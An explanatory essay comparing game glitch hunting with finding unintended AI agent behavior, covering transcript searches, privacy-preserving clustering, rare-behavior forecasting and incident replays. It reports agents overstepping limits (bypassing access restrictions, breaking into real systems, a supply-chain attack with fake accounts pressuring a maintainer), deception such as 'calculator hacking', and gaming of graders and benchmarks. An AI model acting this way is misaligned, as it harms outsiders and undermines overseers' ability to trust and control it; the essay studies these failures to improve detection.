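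Two days later, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the cases into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
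- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

The detailed cases arose in ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection, according to a Korean summary of the review, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

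Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't easily check this because the company withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to the Korean summary, the ban will last until Anthropic has checked its security and monitoring. Anthropic believes some failures might not have happened if the instructions had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, but it acknowledges that people give agents vague tasks every day.

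Cutting off an agent's access to the web protects outsiders immediately, but it doesn't change the agent, and neither do other repairs to an environment. Anthropic is also changing its training to make Claude less likely to work around restrictions. Its evaluators can no longer test in the setting where some of this behavior appeared, so they will have to simulate websites.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

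Anthropic had explained a month earlier, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), how it searches its own records. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

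In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the search found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set with internet access that the search had left out, and found a fourth incident there. A search like this covers only the records that someone thinks to include, whereas Windows Error Reporting can receive a report from any computer whose user allows it.

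Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations, training environments and elsewhere. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9 percent, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

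The four known incidents served as a small test of the search, much as planted faults would. The search found all four, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47 percent, and the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like.

At this scale, a search that wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would produce 481 false alarms alongside the four real incidents. At one in a thousand, it would produce 481,000, far too many for people to read. A first-stage filter leaves fewer transcripts for the second stage to check, but it also drops any incident that lacks the expected signs. A search can also miss incidents that fall below its severity threshold. When Anthropic published these results in September, the agent had already sent its false tip, but a search for break-ins could reasonably have passed over a form on a police website.

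### Grouping conversations that nobody reads

A company can let its models read transcripts of its own tests with few worries about privacy. Customers' conversations are more sensitive, since they may contain medical questions, contracts or unreleased code. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying such conversations without having people read them. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
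2. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups the similar ones.
3. A model gives each group a name and a summary.
4. Staff see only groups above a minimum size, so that no individual stands out.

These groups are the closest equivalent to crash buckets, but they depend heavily on what the model describes. If it describes what each user wanted, a conversation in which the agent repaired the leap-year program and one in which it edited the test would both go into a group about fixing date errors, just as different faults can share a crash bucket. The edited test might instead be grouped with other cases of agents changing the checks on their work, but only if someone thinks to ask the model to describe how the agent got its result.

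The software may also put one trick in several groups if the descriptions repeat the agents' own phrases. For example, three agents might do the same thing, but one might report that it "updated an expected value", another that it "corrected an outdated test" and a third that it "brought the test into line with the program".

The minimum size makes this worse for rare behavior. Suppose a trick occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and staff study a million conversations with a minimum group size of 50. There will be about ten examples, too few to form a visible group of their own. With ten million conversations there will be about 100, but staff will see the trick only if most of them land in the same group. The minimum protects individuals' privacy by hiding events that happened to only a few people. Microsoft, by contrast, could look at a bucket that contained a single crash report.

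Anthropic added further safeguards when research partners used another of its tools, Anthropic Insights, to study conversations. It first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The process also included a legal review and a manual check of the output.

Privacy also makes it harder to reproduce a fault. The developer of *Prosperous Universe* found the second fuel exploit by going through everything the attacker had done. A summary of a group of conversations doesn't contain that level of detail. Windows Error Reporting begins with a short label and requests more data only about crashes that need explaining. Agent developers could similarly start with summaries and ask a few users for permission to read a whole transcript. Some users would refuse, perhaps because they had benefited from the agent's shortcut.

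### Tests made from real conversations

In the production evaluations that OpenAI described in December 2025, software takes ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, deletes the old model's reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated monitors then check the new reply for deception and other misbehavior. Because real users wrote the requests, nobody has to invent the situations, and the requests contain fewer signs that the model is being tested.

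These tests brought out a behavior in GPT-5.1 that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It learned this form of reward hacking because a bug caused training to reward superficial use of the web tool. A user who received a correct answer would have had no reason to complain.

The calculator trick made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release, according to a passage from OpenAI's account quoted by the forum user Jayjader. How often the trick occurred therefore depends on how often the model was deceptive overall. If one reply in 1,000 was deceptive, for example, more than one in 2,000 involved the trick.

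OpenAI built the tests entirely from conversations with the previous model, GPT-5, yet they revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1. This is encouraging evidence that old conversations can expose new faults. The monitors could detect this one because it involved deception, which they checked for. If the model had openly used the browser for arithmetic, they might not have flagged it, even though the training bug would have been the same.

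OpenAI now checks for the behavior in new models, much as a game studio runs regression tests. The safety tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking include a category called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". For those tests, OpenAI also used conversations with an earlier model to estimate how often the new one would break particular rules. It expected 99.9534 percent of outputs to comply with its harassment policy even without its other safeguards, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs.

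The method works best for a single reply. In a longer conversation, the user's next message responds to what the old model wrote, so it may not make sense after the new model's answer. An agent's next action also depends on what its tools return. To test an agent over many steps, developers need copies of the files and websites involved, or a simulator that makes up the tool results.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to see

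A model may show no misbehavior in a test of 1,000 requests and still misbehave every day after release, when it handles far more requests. In the arithmetic of rare faults, every hour of play had the same chance of a fault. But requests to a model differ widely, and a few unusual ones may carry most of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest requests in a small test to estimate how risky the worst requests will be in a much larger set.

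They first measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. A request that has produced only harmless answers may still have a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting the behavior. They can find this probability by having the model answer the same request many times. If they are interested in one particular answer, they can calculate its probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

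The forecast relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the highest scores follow the pattern called a Gumbel distribution. The score that only one request in *n* exceeds should then rise in a straight line as log *n* increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that corresponds to that score. The straight line is equivalent to

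−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* come from fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

This invented example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest single request has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* falls from 4 to 3, so multiplying *n* by ten multiplies it by 0.75. The formula predicts the same factor for each further tenfold increase in *n*, giving 2.25 and then about 1.69.

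| Riskiest request in | −log *Q* | Chance of the behavior | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

Many low risks can also add up. Because each request has its own *p*, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all the requests. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance by combining measured and forecast probabilities, because *Q*(*n*) alone doesn't give it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to a related question, the chance that at least one of *n* future requests will have a risk above a chosen threshold.

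To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86 percent when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000.

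But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on the whole distribution of scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to believe that a model is safe to release.

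The researchers also gave a model many standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 0.14 in cases where no bad choice had reached a probability of 0.5 in the test, which are the cases where a forecast matters most. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match how it acts.

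A developer has to name a behavior before forecasting it, so the method can't discover an unintended strategy. It also assumes that later requests will resemble those in the test. If users start giving an agent new kinds of work, the forecast may fail, just as early crash counts failed to reveal Ubisoft's "time bombs". A developer can afford to have a model answer a question 10,000 times, but probably can't afford to have an agent repeat a task lasting several hours that many times.

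### Replaying an attack on a software project

If an incident is discovered, investigators can try to reproduce it. In the test that led to AISI's July incident, agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and the developer's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

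In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target uses. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have mistakenly believed that they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by changing what the model knew.

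A long run contains more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers made such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of its commands, so nothing it did could reach the real maintainer. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

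After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Such an order would normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions, where the model might have been more likely to follow it.

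These results make an honest mistake an unlikely explanation. They also suggest that evaluators can't learn how an agent will behave just by asking it. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

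The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training had favored completing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

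### A hundred similar situations

Replaying one incident can't show whether the behavior is common, so the researchers generated 100 other simulated security exercises in which an agent might be tempted to attack an outsider. When a model did not carry out the attack, they also recorded the main explanation it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
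|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for a model's behavior matter as much as how often it occurs. GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver an attack, mainly because of obstacles such as the difficulty of creating an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past them.

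The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that the exercise was an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to assess, because it stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed nobody was there.

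### Why a single replay proves little

If a game is built to allow it, a programmer can replay a session exactly from a recording of the player's inputs and the starting value for the game's random numbers. When a character falls through the floor, the programmer can replay the session to reproduce the fall, then change one line of code and replay it again. If the character now stays on the floor, the change made the difference.

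With a model, investigators have to compare rates over many runs. Three attacks in 25 runs is a rate of 12 percent, but at the 95 percent confidence level the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. Ten clean runs after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair had worked, because a model that still attacked in 12 percent of runs would have a 28 percent chance of producing ten clean ones.

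AISI's replay also differed from the original incident because the simulator had to invent how the outside world would respond. The replay is therefore better evidence of the model's tendencies than of exactly what would have happened next in July. The original transcript showed only that Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, which fits both an honest mistake and an excuse. In the replay, the researchers could tell these apart by changing the model's information and running it again.

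Evaluators should be slow to dismiss an incident that they can't reproduce. CCP's testers closed an early report of the starbase bug because they couldn't reproduce it. Game testers usually stop after five attempts. If a behavior occurs in 12 percent of runs, five attempts would miss it more than half the time, and an evaluator would need 24 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

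## Reports from speedrunners and glitch hunters

Some players will spend years on a fault that a studio's tester would abandon after five attempts. Speedrunners compete to finish games as fast as possible, and many use glitches to skip parts of a game. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer et al., 2024) describes a trick called Barrier Skip in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*. Speedrunners suspected it was possible for years before someone did it by accident, and it took them years more to learn to repeat it.

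### Rules, records and proof

Speedrun.com, the main website for speedruns, holds over 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users, according to *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025). Most games have several categories, each with its own rules and leaderboard. In Any%, players may reach the ending by any means, including glitches. In 100%, they must complete every objective on a list that the game's community has agreed on, and in Glitchless, they may not use glitches.

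Players often disagree about what counts as a glitch. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) explains that communities often settle their rules by poll, and that some list which techniques they allow or ban. Speedrunners therefore don't have to work out what the designers intended, which is the hard part of the oracle problem for a tester.

A runner who claims a time must submit a video. Moderators, usually volunteers who know the game well, check it against the rules. So a runner who sets a record with a new trick also gives everyone else a recording to study and copy. The players who exploited *EVE Online*'s starbases had an incentive to keep their exploit secret, since they profited only while nobody else knew about it.

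Different people do different parts of the work. Runners practice until they can perform a whole route. Glitch hunters look for new faults, whether or not they race, and toolmakers write software for both. Someone also has to plan the route, because a skip can cause problems later in the run. In *BioShock*, one skip saved time but left the player without a skill, so runners had to play some levels differently.

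### Tools for taking a game apart

Glitch hunters often play on an emulator, a program that imitates a game console. It can save the exact state of the game and restore it later, or run the game one frame at a time instead of at the usual 60 or so frames per second. A memory viewer shows the numbers the game is storing, such as a character's speed. Enthusiasts have also reconstructed the source code of some games. Their version of *Super Mario 64* has over 600,000 lines.

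Players use these tools to make tool-assisted speedruns. They choose which buttons to press on each frame, go back to an earlier point whenever something fails, and save the finished sequence for software to play back. One run published on TASVideos, a site for these speedruns, lasts under seven minutes, and its creator estimates having gone back about 20,000 times while making it.

A glitch hunter can use a tool-assisted run to show that a game permits a trick before anyone can perform it by hand. Cook and colleagues note that players once considered many *Super Mario Bros.* tricks possible only with tools. People have since learned to do some of them by hand, or found easier ways to trigger them.

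In *Your glitch discoveries*, a discussion on the TASVideos forum, an experienced player says that people find some glitches by luck in casual play and others by building on what someone else has found. The player also recommends making two things happen at once, such as dying while talking to someone or while picking up an item.

This worked in *Bubble Ghost*, where the player guides a bubble from room to room. If the bubble burst just as it reached an exit, it reappeared on the other side of the same room. The game had already changed the bubble's starting point as if the bubble had moved on, but it was still in the old room. The hunter only needed to find two events that the programmers had probably handled separately, without predicting this particular fault. Professional testers look for emergent bugs in much the same way.

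Memory viewers can reveal clues that are hard to see on the screen. In *Trip World*, the same player watched the character's horizontal speed in memory and noticed that some enemies could give the character a burst of speed for a single frame. This was sometimes enough to push the character into a wall.

### From six hours to 17 minutes

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (Nintendo 64, 1998) has one of the best-documented speedrunning histories of any game. In *Using Glitches for… Speedrunning?*, Reid (2026) estimates that ordinary play takes 25 to 35 hours. The oldest recorded speedrun took 6 hours 45 minutes in 2003, when many communities discouraged glitches. In 2005 a runner finished in 5 hours 4 minutes, deliberately using a glitch that made the hero, Link, briefly invincible.

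In 2012 players found a much bigger shortcut. They could go through a door in the first dungeon in a particular way and arrive in the villain's collapsing tower at the end of the game, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 12 years Zelda speedrunners just made Ocarina of Time's most popular*. By 2019 the record was 16 minutes 58 seconds, set by a runner who had spent four years trying to get below 17 minutes, according to Kotaku Australia. Any later records seemed likely to be only seconds faster.

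### How a carried rock leads to the credits

Link's boomerang can pick up objects and bring them back. In October 2019, a player known as Glitches0and0stuff noticed that the boomerang could end up carrying a door if Link changed rooms while it was carrying something. Players had seen similar oddities as early as 2007, but by 2019 they had much better tools for examining the game's memory, and they worked out the cause.

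The same fault affects objects that Link carries himself. The game's memory is like a long row of numbered boxes, and the glitch works as follows:

1. The game keeps the details of each object, such as a rock's position and angle, in its own group of boxes.
2. When Link picks up a rock, the game makes a note of the rock's box number. While he carries it, the game keeps copying the position of his hands and the direction he is facing into those boxes, so that the rock moves with him.
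3. When Link enters a new area, the game normally empties the boxes of objects he has left behind but keeps whatever he is carrying. A camera glitch lets him pick up a rock without the game marking it as something to keep.
4. Link walks into the next area. The game empties the rock's boxes but keeps its note of the box number.
5. The game puts something else in those boxes, such as a door or part of its own program. It continues to copy Link's position and direction into them, overwriting what is there.

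Players call this stale reference manipulation, because the note, or reference, is out of date. The game usually crashes. But a player can control what the game writes by choosing where Link stands and which way he faces. The player can also influence what goes into the boxes by collecting certain items and crossing between areas in a certain order.

This is an emergent bug. A carried rock should move with Link, and a game with little memory has to reuse that memory. The bug appears only when the game reuses the rock's memory while still treating Link as holding the rock.

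Two weeks after reporting the boomerang's behavior, Glitches0and0stuff used the fault to change what was inside a treasure chest. Two weeks after that, players had made the game run their own instructions, known as arbitrary code execution. Phenixx Gaming's *Ocarina of Time World Speedrun Records Get Smashed* (2020) reports that the glitch hunter MrCheeze used tools to jump straight to the closing credits on January 3, 2020, and repeated this on a real Nintendo 64 on January 15. At first nobody knew whether a person could do it during a run, but the record soon fell to 12 minutes 59 seconds.

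In a later version, the runner puts the instructions in the name players give Link at the start. When the game removes a fairy from an area, a short routine turns off the fairy's light by changing two places in memory. The runner uses the carried rock to make this routine read Link's name. The game stores letters as numbers, so half of a well-chosen name can turn the grass into an exit, and the other half can select the scene to play. The runner then walks to a new area, and the credits begin.

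The record was below ten minutes by February 2020 (Nintendo Life, *Speedrunner Beats Zelda Ocarina of Time in Under 10 Minutes*, 2020) and had reached 3 minutes 51 seconds by May 2023 (Guinness World Records, *Fastest Any% completion of Zelda*). Reid gives a time of 3 minutes 47 seconds. The tool-assisted run that took about 20,000 corrections lasted 6 minutes 37 seconds. People now finish almost three minutes faster because they use a better route. Even a perfectly executed run shows only the best result possible with the tricks its author knows.

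### Banning a glitch to find others

Most of the game's categories ban arbitrary code execution because it can do almost anything, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview*. Zelda Dungeon's *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina* reports that the most active category, which bans stale reference manipulation altogether, had 1,135 recorded runners in early 2024.

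Runners in that category still had a reason to look for other glitches. In January 2024 one of them accidentally found a faster replacement for the 2012 shortcut, building on ideas that hunters had been discussing since 2017. When the game was 27 years old, players discovered how to skip most of another dungeon and save two minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *The Legend of Zelda*. Neither trick helps a player who can jump from the first village to the credits, so both might have gone unnoticed if everyone had been free to use that exploit.

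### Sorting 237 Super Mario glitches

Forward and colleagues at the University of Bristol asked whether game glitches come from the same mistakes as faults in other software. They compared 237 glitches in four Super Mario games, taken from the fan-written Super Mario Wiki, with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of the mistakes behind software faults. They reproduced all but three of the 122 glitches in the three older games. They lacked the skill to perform the 115 in *Super Mario 64*, so they relied largely on other players' videos.

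The largest group, 45 percent of the total, involved events in the wrong order or information left over from earlier. In *Super Mario 64*, for example, Mario can race a turtle to a flagpole. The race begins when Mario comes near the turtle, but if he is in the air, the game doesn't start the clock until he lands. A player can fire Mario from one cannon to the next until he lands at the flagpole, winning in zero seconds.

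Glitches of this kind rose from 28 percent of the total in *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) to 54 percent in *Super Mario 64* (1996). Simpler mistakes, such as letting a number grow too large for the space reserved for it, fell from 50 to 5 percent. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers gained experience and better tools while the games became more complicated. If so, better programming removed many simple faults but not those caused by interactions.

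About a quarter of the glitches, 58 in all, didn't fit anything on the standard list, so the researchers added seven categories.

| New category | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | Mario jumps off a wall onto a castle roof that should be out of reach |
| Correct but surprising behavior | 14 | Mario collects unlimited coins by destroying an enemy's fire |
| Entity limit | 9 | The game runs out of room for objects, and an enemy is invisible |
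| State exit too early | 5 | Mario gets on and straight off a shell, and the music restarts |
| Incorrectly shared behavior | 5 | A flying bullet acts like a lift |
| Improper correction of illegal state | 3 | The game tries to push Mario out of a wall and pushes him through it |
| Failure to recheck a condition | 2 | A vine stops growing when it goes off the screen |

The second category most closely resembles an AI agent's unintended strategy. The software works as programmed, so a check for programming errors would find none.

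The classification is less certain than the counts suggest because the researchers judged each glitch mainly by its visible effects, without inspecting the code. They also acknowledge that several of their new categories resemble faults in ordinary software. The wiki lists some glitches that don't save time, such as the one that restarts the music, so the counts cover what fans have recorded, not just what speedrunners use.

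### Why other searches miss these glitches

Cook and colleagues, some of whom are speedrunners, point out that a studio mainly looks for errors that could spoil the game for players. A glitch that saves a runner ten minutes may be harmless to other players, so a studio that knew about it might reasonably choose not to fix it.

It can also take a long time to find a use for a glitch. The boomerang that carried a door was a curiosity until someone used it to change the contents of a chest. In *Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga*, a player on the TASVideos forum noticed a strange effect while playing around after a run and dismissed it. The player later saw it again, experimented, and found a way to skip half the game. A tester ranking glitches by severity would probably have put the first sighting near the bottom of the list.

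Researchers often limit what AI players can do, which puts them at a further disadvantage. In one competition based on *Super Mario Bros.*, agents chose an action 25 times a second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames a second, so they could not have performed a trick that requires pressing a button on one exact frame. Speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7* repeatedly change the frame rate in the settings menu during a run, and Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has had access to such a menu. TITAN, the language-model tester, may have missed some faults because it chose from about five sensible actions at a time.

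Cook and colleagues tested a search that wasn't limited to sensible moves. They used *Celeste Tech Training*, a small game made to teach the techniques of *Celeste*. Spikes in the game kill a character only if it is moving towards them, so a player can rise through them from below, land, regain the ability to dash through the air, and jump off again. Speedrunners call this a spike jump.

The researchers' software generated sequences of random button presses, entering one only on every fifth frame. It played each sequence from the same starting point and scored the result. It rediscovered the spike jump after what the researchers describe as a short series of runs.

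This shows that a search can find a real speedrunning trick without anyone demonstrating it. But the software always started at a spot designed for practicing that trick, which made the task much easier than finding an unknown glitch somewhere in a large game, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also don't report how many attempts the software needed.

Finding a second way across the spikes would require stopping the software from using the first. A speedrunning community can ban a technique by name and let moderators recognize it, but a program needs an exact definition. The same jump might appear with different timing or a few useless button presses added. Cook and colleagues suggest accepting only solutions that are faster than the known trick, or setting problems that nobody knows how to solve.

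### How developers respond

Nintendo could not fix the original *Ocarina of Time* cartridges after selling them, but it can update a modern game over the internet. It released a remake for the Switch 2 on November 5, 2026. Three days later, Kotzer (2026) reported in *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways* that players could launch Link into the air by having him stand in an open chest, or keep him floating by switching between items.

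Three weeks after the launch, Nintendo released an update that fixed a quest some players couldn't finish. The official notes also mentioned "several issues" without naming them. Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech* (2026) found that these unnamed issues included several of the speedrunners' best tricks, and that every existing route had stopped working. It listed an escape from a treasure chest minigame among the glitches that still worked. Five days later, another update removed a minigame escape, according to the same site's *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026). That update's official notes listed only a fault in recording time trials.

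The fan-run site argues that ordinary players would never trigger most of these glitches, so removing them helped nobody. But it concedes that a careless player might trigger one by reloading a saved game while escaping from the castle. Speedrunners may therefore have exposed a fault worth fixing for everyone, although Nintendo hasn't explained how it found the glitches or why it removed them. Runners can keep their routes by refusing the update, and Qué!'s *Los speedrunners de Zelda Ocarina of Time, en pie de guerra* (2026) reports that they are already looking for new glitches.

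Other developers leave some glitches alone. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) cites a company that removed a bug that let players avoid paying for things and gave them an unfair advantage. But when players found a slightly quicker way to gather materials in another of its games, the company called that a feature. Backus also interviewed six players, who objected to exploits mainly when they spoiled the game for others. Their view fits the difference between a solo speedrun and the fuel exploit in *Prosperous Universe*, though six players is a very small sample.

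Cook and colleagues report that some studios invite speedrunners to test games and increasingly build in features for them, such as timers. They don't say how many faults the invited speedrunners found, so it isn't clear how their results compare with those of professional testers.

### How far the record can be trusted

Speedrunners' discoveries are strong evidence that serious faults can survive both a studio's testing and years of ordinary play. They are much weaker evidence of how many faults a typical game contains, partly because some games get far more attention than others. Guinness World Records' *Speedrun.com* gives an older count of 3.7 million runs across more than 34,000 games, an average of about 110 per game. The Any% category of *Celeste* alone has 6,233 runs. The most likely reason an obscure game has no reported glitches is that nobody has looked for them.

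Hunters also look for particular kinds of glitch, such as those that save time or look funny, and have little reason to study one that makes the game slower. Because nobody records all the hours spent finding nothing, we can't calculate how much searching it takes to find a glitch or estimate how many remain.

Even determined hunters can't reproduce every glitch. One player on the TASVideos forum has been trying for more than ten years to repeat a fall in *Sonic Advance*, in which the character dropped to the bottom of the screen and stayed there. Forward and colleagues mention a runner who finished a level of *Super Mario 64* thanks to a glitch that players attribute to a cosmic ray changing a single bit of the console's memory. If they are right, no sequence of button presses would repeat it.

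The most impressive discoveries also took a long time. Players needed about 21 years to find and explain the fault that leads to the credits in *Ocarina of Time*. The cartridge didn't change during those years, so anyone could check an old report or try a new tool on an old mystery. Another member of the forum, who documented bugs in the online card game *Hearthstone*, found that work frustrating because the developers kept changing the game.

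## Reports from outsiders who test AI agents

Outsiders have also caught AI agents gaming their tests. In the best-documented cases, the outsiders ran code or read transcripts that the developers had published, so they needed no special access.

### Fast programs that skipped the work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an automated system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU chips used for AI. Language models proposed kernels, and a grader timed each kernel and checked its output. The system then used the fastest correct kernels as examples for the next round.

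Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) released about 30,000 of the kernels with *The AI CUDA Engineer*, so anyone with a suitable GPU could test them. Outsiders who tried could not confirm the speeds, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The Twitter user @main_horse then found that the system had cheated.

Sakana confirmed this within days. In its revised paper, it credits the user and explains that the system had found a memory exploit in the grader, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company first said this had happened in "a number of cases", and the revised paper says "a small percentage of cases".

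*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, the set of 250 tasks that Sakana used. The grader runs a reference program to get the right answer, then runs the new kernel. A kernel that can read the reference program's answer from memory can return it as its own output. It will also look extremely fast, because it has done no calculation.

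Sakana strengthened the grader, but the tasks themselves still had loopholes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports results from a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks. On average, its kernels appeared to be 3.13 times as fast as the original code across all the tasks, but 1.49 times as fast on the tasks without known loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast.

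Sakana could have avoided some of this, because METR had already published results on a version of KernelBench that left out the tasks METR considered flawed. Sakana kept the original tasks to make comparison simple. Sakana's new benchmark tests each kernel with several kinds of input, so a kernel that works for only one kind will fail. The maintainers of KernelBench also revised their tasks and tests after feedback from users. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common tricks, such as calling an existing operation instead of writing a kernel.

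### Answers in the project's history

SWE-bench Verified is a selection of tasks from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench. To set up a task, SWE-bench's software restores an open-source project to the version just before programmers fixed a bug.

Most projects save their versions with a tool called Git, and going back to an old version does not delete the later ones. An agent could therefore list every saved version, find the one that fixed the bug, and copy the fix.

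In September 2025, a public report on the code-sharing site GitHub showed agents doing this. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the finding to a user called jacobkahn. The evidence was in the agents' transcripts, which recorded each command. In one transcript quoted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a model working on the testing tool pytest wrote that later versions had already fixed the bug, and decided to apply the same fix.

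Members of the SWE-bench team confirmed the flaw in that discussion. They had written code to remove the later versions and believed it was enough. They had also read many transcripts without noticing the problem, and they thought only recent models exploited it. The flaw was therefore like an old game glitch that nobody could use until players had better tools.

The team released corrected copies of the tasks and said the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs. Another user pointed out that this estimate rested on a quick preliminary search. The team also began building a website to make transcripts easier for outsiders to browse.

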